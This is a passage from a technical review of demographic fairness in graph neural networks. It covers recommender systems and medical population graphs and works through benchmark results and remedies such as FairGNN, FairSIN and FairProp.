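Users as a whole seem to benefit from aggregation, though by varying amounts. On data from Gowalla, a location-sharing service, LightGCN's top 20 suggestions included 18.3% of the places that He and colleagues had held back for testing, compared with 16.4% for Mult-VAE, a recommender that doesn't use a graph. On Amazon books, both found about 4.1% of the held-back items. These averages do not show whether every group of users benefited.

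With no rounds of aggregation, LightGCN becomes matrix factorisation, an older method that learns users' and items' lists directly from past choices. Matrix factorisation is the counterpart of the MLP baseline in lending, but it contrasts less sharply with the graph model because it also uses other people's choices to decide what to suggest. The majority would therefore still influence Dina's recommendations if the graph were removed.

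### Three harms and how to measure them

The most studied harm is that some groups of users get worse recommendations than others. To measure quality, researchers hide some of each user's past choices and check whether the system suggests them. The usual score, NDCG, gives more credit for hidden items near the top of the list. A hidden item in position $k$ scores $1/\log_2(k+1)$, which is 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. NDCG divides the total by the best total possible for that user. Researchers then measure the harm as the difference between two groups' average scores. Some papers confusingly call this difference demographic parity, a term normally used for comparing rates of favourable decisions.

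Creators and sellers can lose exposure even when users are satisfied. One way to measure this is to compare a group's share of suggestions with its share of the catalogue. If women recorded 30% of a service's songs but their songs make up 15% of its suggestions, they get half the exposure that a proportional distribution would give them. The comparison requires knowing who made each item. Many studies instead measure the share of suggestions that go to unpopular items, regardless of who made them.

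Stereotyped suggestions are harder to detect. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) calls a system unfair if demographic groups with similar preferences receive systematically different recommendations. It therefore checks both how evenly recommendations are distributed across groups and whether users with similar interests get the same opportunities. For example, if 100 men and 100 women have all read the same programming books, and a service suggests an engineering course to 60 of the men and 30 of the women, the gap is 30 percentage points.

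An NDCG test could miss that gap. If women in the data took fewer engineering courses, perhaps because the service rarely showed them any, leaving these courses off their lists improves the score.

### How large are the gaps between users?

*Fair Augmentation for Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Boratto, Fabbri and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest set of figures. The table gives the NDCG of the top ten suggestions, multiplied by 100, before any fairness correction. The last column shows the smallest and largest gaps among nine graph models.

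| Data | Users | Groups | LightGCN score | LightGCN gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, films | 6,040 | 72% men, 28% women | 12.54 | 1.70 | 0.77–2.27 |
| MovieLens, films | 6,040 | 57% aged up to 33, 43% older | 12.54 | 2.07 | 0.82–2.75 |
| Last.FM, music | 4,546 | 78% men, 22% women | 17.27 | 2.95 | 1.77–3.38 |
| Last.FM, music | 4,546 | 61% aged up to 33, 39% older | 17.27 | 2.28 | 2.19–3.16 |
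| Foursquare, New York | 4,832 | 63% men, 37% women | 7.80 | 0.10 | 0.01–1.09 |
| Foursquare, Tokyo | 7,240 | 88% men, 12% women | 8.69 | 0.31 | 0.15–1.25 |
| Rent the Runway, clothes | 5,050 | 54% aged up to 33, 46% older | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.05–0.67 |

LightGCN's gender gap is 17% of its average score on Last.FM and 14% on MovieLens. On the Foursquare data, which record visits to places, most of the gaps are small enough to be chance. The Tokyo sample, for example, has only about 880 women. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap has a standard error of about 0.36 points, which is larger than LightGCN's gap there.

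These figures are absolute differences, so they don't show which group gets worse suggestions. A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean worse suggestions for that group. On MovieLens, the more accurate models mostly had larger gender gaps (a correlation of 0.93 across the nine models). NGCF, the most accurate, had a score of 13.44 and a gap of 2.27, while DirectAU had a score of 10.24 and a gap of 1.27. If the overall scores are averages over users, both men and women got better suggestions from NGCF, whichever group each model favoured. The pattern was different on the Foursquare data, where DirectAU had the largest gap in New York despite being one of the least accurate models.

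*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that, before any attack, women received slightly worse suggestions than men in both systems in the table.

| System and data | NDCG, men | NDCG, women | Precision, men | Precision, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, MovieLens | 6.06 | 5.87 | 2.02% | 1.81% |
| NCF (no graph), Last.FM | 24.64 | 24.44 | 10.85% | 9.06% |

Precision is the share of suggested items that the user had chosen. On Last.FM, precision was 16% lower for women than for men, but NDCG was less than 1% lower. Women may have had fewer hidden choices for the system to find, which limits precision but NDCG largely adjusts for this. The table shows that women can be at a disadvantage without a graph, but it can't show whether the graph made a difference because the two systems ran on different data.

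### Are graph models less fair than other recommenders?

*Auditing Consumer- and Producer-Fairness in Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2023) compared four graph-based recommenders, including LightGCN, with two classical ones. It used purchases from three Amazon categories, with between 3,042 and 5,842 users each, and tried 48 settings for every model. The graph models were more accurate, but the classical models gave unpopular items much more exposure. Neither kind was clearly fairer to users.

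For that comparison, Anelli and colleagues divided users into four equal groups by how many items they had chosen, then measured how much the models' predicted ratings varied between the groups. This is at most indirect evidence on whether occasional shoppers get worse suggestions, which would be a form of the degree bias described earlier. Because the groups were not demographic, the comparison shows nothing about women or older people.

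The result on exposure is hard to interpret for two reasons. One of the classical models, RP3β, is itself a random walk on the graph of users and items, with a built-in penalty for popular items. The comparison also appears only as a chart in which the best model on each measure scores 1 and the worst 0, so readers can't tell how large the differences are.

A second experiment, on men's products, compared eight graph models. User fairness depended heavily on the settings, and no design was consistently best. Differences in item exposure were clearer. At their best, models that pass messages explicitly along the graph gave 38% of suggestions to unpopular items, compared with 18% for those that use a mathematical shortcut. Anelli and colleagues conclude that graph models trade both user fairness and item exposure for accuracy, but their comparison with the classical models does not fully support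 this for user fairness.

### Why popular items gain

An item's popularity is its degree in the graph. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*, calculate how strongly an item affects the lists of users within its reach during training. An item with degree $d$ appears in $d$ training examples. In each of them, the square-root weighting described earlier adds a factor of $\sqrt{d}$. Its total influence is therefore proportional to

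$$d \times \sqrt{d} = d^{3/2}.$$

Training moves users' recommendation lists towards the items they chose, so popular items have the most influence. An item with four times as many users has eight times the influence, and further rounds extend that influence to users who never chose the item.

The derivation assumes that the rest of the formula is about the same for every item, which Chen and colleagues' measurements roughly support. It also largely leaves out the training examples that push users away from items they did not choose, which could offset part of the effect.

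Chen and colleagues also tested LightGCN on Gowalla with different numbers of rounds. With more rounds, accuracy rose gradually, but the share of suggestions outside the most popular 20% of places fell sharply. The gain in accuracy may be small compared with that loss. In He and colleagues' tests on Gowalla, going from one round to four raised the share of held-back places that appeared in the top 20 suggestions only from 17.6% to 18.3%.

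### When popularity bias harms a social group

Suppose a music service has 1,000 songs, 200 of them popular, and women recorded 300 of the total. How popularity bias affects women depends on how many of their songs are popular.

| Women's share of popular songs | Women's share of other songs | Women's share of suggestions if popular songs get 80% | Same, if popular songs get 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
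| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 35% | 15% | 12.5% |

In the first row, obscure songs lose exposure but women as a group do not. In the second, women's share of exposure is half their share of the catalogue, and a stronger preference for popular songs reduces it further. If women's songs are less popular because radio stations seldom played them, the recommender extends that exclusion to new listeners. The same bias against an obscure brand of phone cable harms its seller, but it doesn't harm a social group unless sellers of such brands tend to belong to the same one.

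Popularity bias can also harm users, because the size of a group limits how popular its favourites can become. In the MovieLens data, a film watched by 30% of the men and none of the women would reach 21.5% of users, while one watched by 30% of the women and none of the men would reach only 8.5%. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the men's film would have about four times the influence on users' lists. Real audiences overlap far more. The effect should be strongest for small groups with distinctive tastes, such as speakers of a minority language.

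The results of Chen and colleagues and of Anelli and colleagues support the claim that graph models can favour popular items. Neither study grouped items by who made them, so their data cannot establish whether this reduces exposure for women or minority creators.

### Guessing who a user is from what they click

Platforms can also use the graph to infer a user's characteristics, a task called user profiling. *Do Graph Neural Networks Build Fair User Models?* (2022) tested two GNNs, CatGCN and RHGN, on data from the Chinese shopping sites Alibaba and JD. The models predicted users' gender from the products they clicked on, and the study compared the predictions for two age groups. Purificato's doctoral dissertation (2025) reports the full results as averages and standard deviations over ten runs.

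| Data | Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the more common gender | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 166,958 users | CatGCN | 78.7% | 74.7% | 4.6 ± 1.9 | 14.7 ± 8.0 |
| Alibaba | RHGN | 81.2% | 74.7% | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 13.3 ± 8.6 |
| JD, 38,322 users | CatGCN | 72.1% | 64.2% | 3.3 ± 1.3 | 5.0 ± 1.7 |
| JD | RHGN | 73.5% | 64.2% | 0.9 ± 0.7 | 4.1 ± 1.7 |

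Because neither gender is a favourable outcome, the equal opportunity gap here means only that the model correctly identified users of one gender more often in one age group than in the other. Purificato's example of the harm is an age group that keeps receiving advertisements aimed at the opposite sex. Closing the gap would fix that but not stereotyping, since a model that guessed everyone's gender correctly could still send all the women advertisements for cosmetics.

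Purificato attributes RHGN's smaller gaps to its ability to represent several kinds of interaction. That explanation is doubtful, because clicks were the only link between users and products in both datasets. For equal opportunity, the differences between the models are also small compared with the variation between runs. The study has no baseline without a graph, so it cannot show how much of any gap comes from the graph.

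Purificato, Boratto and De Luca later recalculated the gaps with their signs in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis* (2024). On Alibaba, the equal opportunity gap was +13.9 points for CatGCN and −13.3 for RHGN, so the two models appear to favour opposite age groups. Their demographic parity gaps also had opposite signs. A simpler explanation might be that the two programs numbered the age groups differently, but either way, absolute gaps would have hidden the discrepancy.

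They also split Alibaba's users into the seven age groups in the original data. RHGN assigned the gender it treated as the positive class to between 72% and 92% of users in each group. When they merged the seven groups into two, the rates were 89% and 80%. The merged group with the 89% rate included an age group with a rate of 81%, and the other included an age group with a rate of 89%. A correction based on the merged groups would have moved both age groups' rates in the wrong direction.

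The merged gap was 9 points, five times the gap in the 2022 results for the same model and data. The two tests seem to have divided the ages differently, since the merged groups contain 65% and 35% of users in one and 57% and 43% in the other. The age cutoff may therefore affect the gap more than the choice of model does.

### What the public datasets cannot show

None of these studies examined a live service, and their data are old for a field that changes quickly. The MovieLens ratings come from people who joined the site in 2000, and Alibaba released its click data in 2018. Newer research often has the same limits because tools are built around the same datasets. For example, *FairUP* (Abdelrazek, Purificato and colleagues, 2023) describes software for testing user profiling that includes Alibaba, JD, Pokec-z and NBA as its ready-made datasets.

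Gender is binary in every dataset that includes it, and the audits above do not compare users by race, income or disability. A service could work badly for blind users or speakers of a minority language and still show no gap on any measure in this section.

The data also leave out the people most likely to get poor suggestions. Boratto and colleagues' film, music and Foursquare data include only users with at least 20 recorded choices. This excludes new and occasional users, whose recommendations depend on very few items, and anyone who gave up on a service because it had nothing for them. If one group gives up more often than another, the gap among the remaining users can be small because the worst-served have already left.

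Hidden choices are an imperfect test even for the users who remain. If Dina would have loved a Tamil film but was never shown it, the data don't record that she would have liked it, and a recommender that suggests the film gets no credit.

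## What is known about graph-transmitted bias in medical diagnosis?

Very little is known about whether patient graphs make diagnosis less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. The best-known studies of population graphs report accuracy for all patients together, and the few audits by sex or race mostly concern other kinds of graph. The risk still deserves attention because researchers often deliberately use patients' sex to define the edges. It is also unclear whether hospitals would benefit from these graphs, since methods without them have done about as well on the standard datasets.

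### How sex becomes part of the graph

*Spectral Graph Convolutions for Population-based Disease Prediction* (Parisot, Ktena and colleagues, 2017) introduced the approach, and *Disease Prediction using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Parisot, Ktena and colleagues, 2018) tested it more fully. Both papers cover two tasks. The first is to tell autistic people from others in ABIDE, a collection of brain scans from 20 sites. The researchers used scans from 871 people, 403 of them autistic. Each person is a node, and the node's features describe how closely activity in each pair of 111 brain regions rises and falls together.

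The second task is to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease, using data from 540 people in ADNI, a North American study. The features are the volumes of 138 brain structures. Here each node is a scan, so someone scanned four times has four nodes.

As in the German and Credit benchmarks, the researchers computed the edges. For autism, the weight of the edge between people $v$ and $w$ is

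$$W(v,w) = \text{Sim}(v,w)\times\big[\mathbb{1}(\text{same sex}) + \mathbb{1}(\text{same site})\big]$$

where $\text{Sim}$ is larger when their scans are more alike. Two women scanned at the same site get twice the weight of two equally similar women from different sites. A man and a woman from different sites get no edge at all. For Alzheimer's disease, an age difference of less than two years takes the place of a shared site, and $\text{Sim}$ is 10 for two scans of the same person and 1 otherwise. (The 2018 paper prints 0 instead of 1, which would remove every edge between different people and is presumably a misprint.)

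These choices have clinical reasons. Sites use different scanners and protocols, so scans from the same site are easier to compare. Brain volumes vary with age and sex, so a structure that looks shrunken compared with a man's may be normal for a woman.

The stated reason for using sex in the graph is weaker for autism. Parisot and colleagues cite evidence that autism affects females less often. Supekar, de los Angeles and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning identifies robust gender differences in functional brain organization*, put the rates at about 1 in 42 males and 1 in 189 females, and note that most studies have neglected females. These rates depend on who gets diagnosed, so if doctors miss autism more often in girls, a graph based on the difference in rates will also reflect those missed diagnoses.

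The rule rarely connects men with women. Dong, Batalle and Deprez (2025), in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, list the number of men and women at each site for 870 of the same 871 people. Only 144 are women, and five of the 20 sites scanned no women. Applying the edge rule to these counts gives 273,471 edges within a sex and 8,691 between the sexes. Sensitive homophily is therefore 97%, compared with 72% for random edges. This is as high as in the Credit graph, but here it follows directly from a design decision.

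### Did the graph improve diagnosis?

In the 2018 paper, the graph network was clearly more accurate than three methods without a graph.

| Task | Graph network | MLP | Ridge classifier | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 70.4% | 63.0% | 65.3% | 61.0% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 80.0% | 70.4% | 67.2% | 68.8% |

However, the comparison favours the graph network. The researchers tuned it on the full datasets, including people later used for testing, and reused its settings for the MLP. The graph network also received sex, site or genetic information through its edges, while the methods without a graph used only the scans.

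On the Alzheimer's task, most of the gain seems to come from the patients' own repeated scans. Removing the extra weight on edges between scans of the same person lowered performance by about 10 points, which would bring the graph network down to the MLP's level. Averaging several scans of one patient is sensible, but a gain from doing so is not evidence that other patients' scans help. Parisot and colleagues also warn that this design is likely to favour people with more visits. This bias resembles the degree bias described earlier and would harm poorer patients if they attend fewer appointments.

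*Are Population Graphs Really as Powerful as Believed?* (Mueller, Starck and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with carefully tuned baselines that had access to all the features. In the table, the graph result for autism comes from the 2017 paper.

| Task | People | Best method without a graph | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease or impairment | 564 | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Autism | 871 | 70.5% | 69.5% |
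| Heart disease | 2,900 | 70.6% | 69.7% |
| Intensive care for COVID | 65 | 87.5% | 78.8% |
| Age from brain scans (average error) | 6,406 | 3.42 years | 3.35 years |

The graph network did better only in estimating age, and that difference was not statistically significant. The COVID result is weak evidence because the test set had 16 patients. Mueller and colleagues conclude that earlier papers underestimated how well their baselines could perform. On the Alzheimer's data in the table, an earlier paper reported 70% for a method without a graph, but a random forest reached almost 95%.

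Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for autism, finding no significant differences between algorithms tested under the same conditions. Their best graph model, which combined several networks, was 72.2% accurate, compared with 70.1% for a support vector machine, an older method that does not use a graph. *A Comparative Study of Population-Graph Construction Methods and Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which also estimated age from brain scans, found that fixed population graphs did "not look very promising". These results matter for fairness because a hospital has little reason to accept an added risk for one group if the graph does not improve care for anyone.

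### How missed diagnoses reach a new patient

Suppose a hospital has records of 800 men and 200 women, and 40% of each sex have a certain condition. The records list every man who has it but only half of the women who do, because doctors missed the rest. The hospital links each new patient to ten earlier patients with similar scans, and flags the new patient if the records list more than half of those ten as ill. When a new patient has the condition, on average eight of the ten have it too.

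Now a woman with the condition arrives. If the edges join patients regardless of sex, about eight of her ten neighbours are men and two are women. The records will list 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 of the men and 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 of the women as ill, or 7.2 in total, so the hospital will probably flag her. If the edges join only patients of the same sex, all ten neighbours are women and the records will list only 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4 as ill, so the hospital will probably send her home.

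| Edges | Ill men missed | Ill women missed | Ill women missed if the records were complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore sex | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Only within a sex | 3% | 83% | 3% |

These figures treat the ten neighbours as independent. Linking only patients of the same sex does no harm unless records are incomplete, in which case it concentrates the errors on women. Linking patients regardless of sex then produces fewer errors and spreads them over everyone. Men are slightly worse off in this mixed graph because some of their neighbours are undiagnosed women.

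A GNN transmits missed diagnoses less directly, through training, because it averages the neighbours' scans rather than their diagnoses. Edges between patients of the same sex make women's representations easier to distinguish from men's, and a network trained on these records can then learn that patients with representations like women's are seldom ill. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) supports this account, finding in models without graphs that the harm biased training data did to a group depended on how well the model could distinguish the groups. Leaving sex out of the edges may not be enough, though, since Supekar and colleagues could distinguish autistic females from autistic males by their brain activity.

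The hospital could easily miss the problem, because both graphs are about 80% accurate for women when checked against its own records. Half of the women who are ill are recorded as healthy, so any prediction about an ill woman has an even chance of matching her record. The graph that ignores sex is 96% accurate when checked against women's actual health, while the other is 67% accurate.

### When edges within a sex help

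The same edges can improve diagnosis if a disease looks different in men and women. *Sex Differences in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a review, describes a study of 129 autistic males and 28 autistic females. In certain brain connections, autistic males had higher connectivity than other males, while autistic females had lower connectivity than other females. The finding is tentative because the study included so few autistic females, but it illustrates the kind of difference that could be missed if a graph mixed the sexes.

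Suppose half of each sex has a condition and the records are complete. A certain connection is weak in 80% of ill women and 20% of healthy women, and the pattern is reversed in men. A new patient who is a woman with a weak connection therefore has an 80% chance of being ill. Suppose the hospital compares her with ten patients who also have a weak connection, regardless of sex, and eight are men and two are women. On average, 1.6 of the men and 1.6 of the women are ill, for a total of 3.2 out of ten, so she looks healthy. If all ten are women, eight are ill on average, which matches her actual risk.

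The choice depends on whether the disease differs by sex and whether the records are equally complete for both sexes. A model without a graph could learn the same pattern if it knew each patient's sex, so the example supports using sex in diagnosis more than it supports using a graph.

In the autism data, including sex in the edges made little difference to overall accuracy. Parisot and colleagues tried several combinations of sex, site, age and scan similarity, and the best was only 3 points more accurate than the worst. They do not report accuracy for men and women separately. Since women were about a sixth of the sample, accuracy for women could have fallen by 10 points while overall accuracy fell by less than 2.

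### Audits by sex and race

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, the most relevant audit of health records, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) predicted type 2 diabetes from the clinical notes of 3,332 patients at one American hospital and 5,802 from a public collection of intensive care records. They compared a GNN with methods that use no graph, including large language models, across race, ethnicity and gender. They concluded that the GNN was generally fairer, although it received no demographic information, and that the language models behaved inconsistently across groups.

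This is encouraging, but each graph covers only one patient. Its nodes are the symptoms, tests, treatments and dates in that patient's notes, so another patient's missed diagnosis cannot affect the result through an edge. The public collection also had only 291 test patients, so few were from the smaller racial groups.

*Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* reports that a new graph model reduced the diagnostic gap between men and women from 15.42% to 1.75%. The nodes are the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram, which record the heart from different angles, so again no edge joins two patients. The model's training was also designed to make it fairer, so the smaller gap cannot be credited to the graph alone.

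*Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes* reports that a graph-based model scored higher for women (F1 = 0.73) than for men (0.61), though the difference could be chance (p = 0.07). The model also scored higher for Hispanic patients (0.82) than for non-Hispanic patients (0.64). The paper gives subgroup results only for the graph-based model. Its score for Black patients was a perfect 1.00, so some of the groups must have been tiny.

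*Integrating Social Determinants of Health into Knowledge Graphs* (Shang, He and colleagues, 2024) examined a graph of drugs, diseases and social circumstances, built from 7,025 hospital discharge notes. The researchers connected drugs first to one social category and then to its opposite, and measured how much a graph convolutional network's scores for drug–disease pairs changed. The average change was 158 for living environment, 92 for economic circumstances and 5 for the presence of social support. The scores have no fixed scale, so it is hard to tell whether these changes are large. The study did not compare the network with a model that uses no graph, and it made no predictions about patients.

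There is even less evidence on brain networks. *Fairness-Aware Estimation of Graphical Models* (2024) estimated how deposits of tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, vary together across the brain. The resulting network had almost the same edges for 755 scans of white people and 118 scans of non-white people. The study did not test diagnosis.

Two systems that compare a patient with similar earlier patients are closer to the worked example, although neither is a GNN. One, in *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection*, missed 15% of the women and 11% of the men who had dementia or would develop it. Among the other patients, it gave false alarms for 15% of women and 26% of men. Under-diagnosis of women could produce this pattern, but so could a real difference in how dementia appears in women and men.

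*Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* uses the 50 most similar past patients to predict a patient's recovery from spine surgery. The researchers found that these matches were equally close for patients of different sex, age, education and native language. Population-graph studies could easily make the same check, which would show whether minority patients have less similar neighbours.

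### Bias in the label without a graph

The best-known case of racial bias in a medical algorithm involved no graph. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's future medical costs and used them as a measure of need. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick minority patients, and so had higher costs. Black patients were therefore less likely to be selected than white patients with the same need.

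According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the tool predicted costs equally well for both groups. The mistake was choosing cost as the outcome to predict. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites an estimate that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre. It is still much stronger evidence of harm than anything published on population graphs, because the tool was in use.

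Removing a graph would not have helped these patients, and removing a population graph might not help either. In the worked example, a model without a graph but given each patient's sex could learn from the same incomplete records that women are seldom ill. The graph adds only any harm beyond what such a model would cause. Researchers can measure that additional harm by training both models on the same records, but to measure the harm from the records themselves, they need more accurate diagnoses for comparison. Recorded diagnoses can be poor even for common diseases. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the date of the recorded diabetes diagnosis disagreed with the notes for 25% of diabetic patients in one dataset and 44% in the other.

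### Clinical use, and what a convincing study would need

None of the population-graph studies described here reports use in patient care, and it is unclear whether any hospital diagnoses people this way. One obstacle is that a new patient was not in the graph when the network was trained. Parisot and colleagues say substantial changes to the graph require retraining, and they expect accuracy to fall at hospitals outside the training data. The 2026 survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* still lists the difficulty of adding new patients as a weakness of the method.

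The accuracy for autism is also far too low for screening. About 1% of people have an autism diagnosis. If a test were right 70% of the time for both autistic and non-autistic people, it would correctly flag seven of every 1,000 people tested and wrongly flag 297.

A convincing study would compare a graph network with well-tuned models that have the same information, including sex and site, and would test the graph with and without using sex to define its edges. It would report missed diagnoses and false alarms separately for each group. Clinicians who had not seen the original records would reassess a sample of patients, including some recorded as healthy, because any missed cases would be among them.

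The study would also need many more women than the autism data contain. Even if half of the 144 women in ABIDE were autistic, an estimate that the system detects 70% of them would have a margin of error of about 11 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 320 autistic women, and a comparison between ethnic groups would need similar numbers in each.

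## Which technical remedies work, and what do they cost?

Several methods shrink the demographic parity gap on benchmark data while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. But their rankings change from paper to paper, a smaller parity gap sometimes comes with a larger gap in errors, and the published averages don't show which group is worse off as a result. Where the graph doesn't improve accuracy, as in the standard credit benchmarks, leaving it out is simpler and hard to improve on.

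The methods differ mainly in where they act: on the graph, on training, on the averaging over neighbours, or on the finished decisions.

### Changing the graph

FairDrop randomly removes edges during training, and removes those between people of the same group more often. Suppose that in the earlier lending example it keeps a quarter of same-group edges and three quarters of the others. Someone with eight contacts in their own group and two outside it then keeps an average of 2 same-group contacts and 1.5 others, so the same-group share falls from 80% to 57%. By the formula derived earlier, the standardised gap in the contacts' average falls from 1.9 to about 0.27. However, the model now learns from an average of 3.5 contacts per person instead of ten. If the lender restores the full graph when it makes decisions, the contacts' averages will separate the groups again.

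EDITS alters both features and edges before training to bring the two groups' distributions closer. It measures their separation by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one group's values would have to move to match the other's. For the two bell curves in the lending example, this is 1.0, the difference between their means. Because EDITS can add edges, it has to compare every pair of people. Pokec-n has about 2.2 billion pairs, and EDITS ran out of memory when Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried it on that dataset in *FairSIN*.

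An edge in the graph can indicate both a person's group and whether that person will repay. Kariotakis and Konar object that editing the graph to remove information about group also disturbs the information about repayment, with no explicit control over the trade-off.

### Changing how the network learns

FairGNN trains a second network, called an adversary, to predict each person's sensitive attribute from their representation. It trains the main network to predict the outcome accurately while making the adversary's predictions inaccurate. In the lending example, an adversary given the average of ten contacts could identify a person's group 83% of the time. Training would adjust the representations to bring that figure down towards 50%. If group membership is correlated with repayment, this adjustment also removes some of the information about repayment.

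Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Over 20 runs on one dataset, Kariotakis and Konar found that FairGNN's accuracy averaged 54%, little better than chance, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Even when training succeeds in hiding group membership from one adversary, a different adversary might still detect it.

*Learning Fair Graph Representations via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea by combining an adversary with a component that alters each representation. The researchers train the system to predict correctly from the original representation and differently from the altered one, so that the original contains the information needed for the prediction and little else.

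NIFTY, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, works with counterfactual pairs. It copies each person's record and flips the sensitive attribute, so that a woman becomes a man on paper, and it makes further copies with slightly altered features and a few missing edges. Training then minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{prediction error} + \lambda\times\text{difference between originals and copies},$$

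where $\lambda$ sets how much the second goal counts. Agarwal and colleagues report that this made five types of GNN 92% fairer on average, in the sense that flipping the attribute changed far fewer predictions.

This is a narrow sense of fairness, because flipping the recorded attribute leaves the woman's income, credit history and contacts unchanged, although all three might have been different had she been a man. A network that ignores the recorded attribute but infers it from her contacts would pass the test.

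### Changing how neighbours are averaged

BeMap, by Lin and colleagues, averages over a balanced sample of neighbours and draws a new sample in each pass through the training data. If a member of group A has eight contacts in A and two in B, the neighbourhood, counting that person, has nine members of A and two of B. BeMap keeps two of each, so it discards seven of the ten contacts. The expected average is then zero for everyone, so the gap between the group means disappears. But the average is noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.5 over four people compared with 0.30 over eleven.

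BeMap cannot balance the contacts of people who have none in the other group, so it keeps a random quarter of their contacts, or four if that is more. This makes their group harder to detect only by adding noise to the averages taken over their contacts, which also makes repayment harder to predict. Such people are common in segregated networks. In Yang and colleagues' copy of Pokec-n, 46,134 of the 66,569 users have no friend from the other region.

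Yang and colleagues' own method, FairSIN, adds information instead of removing it. Before the averaging step, it takes the typical features of each person's contacts in the other group, multiplies them by $\delta$, and adds the result to that person's features. In the lending example, a member of group A has an expected value of +0.5 and their contacts in B have −0.5. With $\delta = 1$, the sum is zero for both groups. With $\delta = 0.5$, half the gap remains, and with $\delta = 2$, the gap is reversed at its original size. Yang and colleagues tried values up to 10, so $\delta$ needs to be chosen carefully.

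For people with no contacts in the other group, FairSIN uses a small neural network to estimate what such contacts would be like. It trains the network on people who do have them. Those people may be unusual, for instance because they moved between regions, so their contacts may be a poor guide to the ones others would have had.

FMP, by Jiang and colleagues, treats aggregation as an optimisation problem. It looks for scores $F$ that minimise

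$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda_s}{2}\operatorname{tr}(F^\top \tilde{L} F)}_{\text{neighbours differ}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{2}\lVert F-X\rVert^2}_{\text{scores leave their start}} + \underbrace{\lambda_f\,\lVert \Delta_s\,\mathrm{SF}(F)\rVert_1}_{\text{groups differ}}.$$

The first term grows when connected people have different scores, and the matrix $\tilde{L}$ encodes who is connected. The second grows as scores move away from their starting values $X$. In the third, $\mathrm{SF}$ converts scores into probabilities and $\Delta_s$ takes the difference between the two groups' averages. The two $\lambda$s weight the first and third terms. Ordinary aggregation minimizes only the first term or the first two. Kariotakis and Konar point out that the third term makes the problem non-convex, so the procedure may not reach the best solution, and that the results depend heavily on the settings.

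### FairProp, worked for four people

Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp replaces that penalty with a strict rule that the groups must have the same mean. It builds on APPNP, a GNN that first scores people from their own features with an MLP and then averages the scores over neighbours for ten rounds. In each round a person's starting score gets a weight of $\gamma$, usually 0.1, and the neighbourhood average gets the rest. After every round, FairProp shifts each person's score:

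$$\text{new score} = \text{score} + \text{overall mean} - \text{mean of the person's group}.$$

Suppose Ann and Bea belong to group A, and Carl and Dan to group B. They are connected in a ring in the order Ann, Bea, Carl, Dan, so everyone has one contact in each group. A GCN-style average gives a weight of one third to the person and to each contact. After the first round, Ann's score is 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.62.

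| | Ann (A) | Bea (A) | Carl (B) | Dan (B) | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| After one round of averaging | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| After the first correction | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After ten corrected rounds | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After ten rounds without correction | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

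The overall mean is 0.50, so the first correction subtracts 0.08 from Ann's and Bea's scores and adds 0.08 to Carl's and Dan's. In the second round, the starting scores bring back a gap of 0.04, which the next correction removes.

A lender that approves everyone scoring above 0.5 would accept Ann and Bea without the correction, and Ann and Dan with it. The correction reduces the parity gap from 100 points to zero, but Bea loses her loan to Dan, whose own record produced a lower score. Whether this is an improvement depends on why group B scored lower. If the records understate its members' reliability, Dan may well be the better risk.

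The correction takes little computation because it needs only one mean per group. Lenders can relax it by allowing a small difference between the means.

### Changing the finished decisions

The simplest intervention changes a model's decisions rather than the network. Merchant and Castillo (2023), in *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*, approve a small, randomly chosen fraction of the minority members whom the model has rejected.

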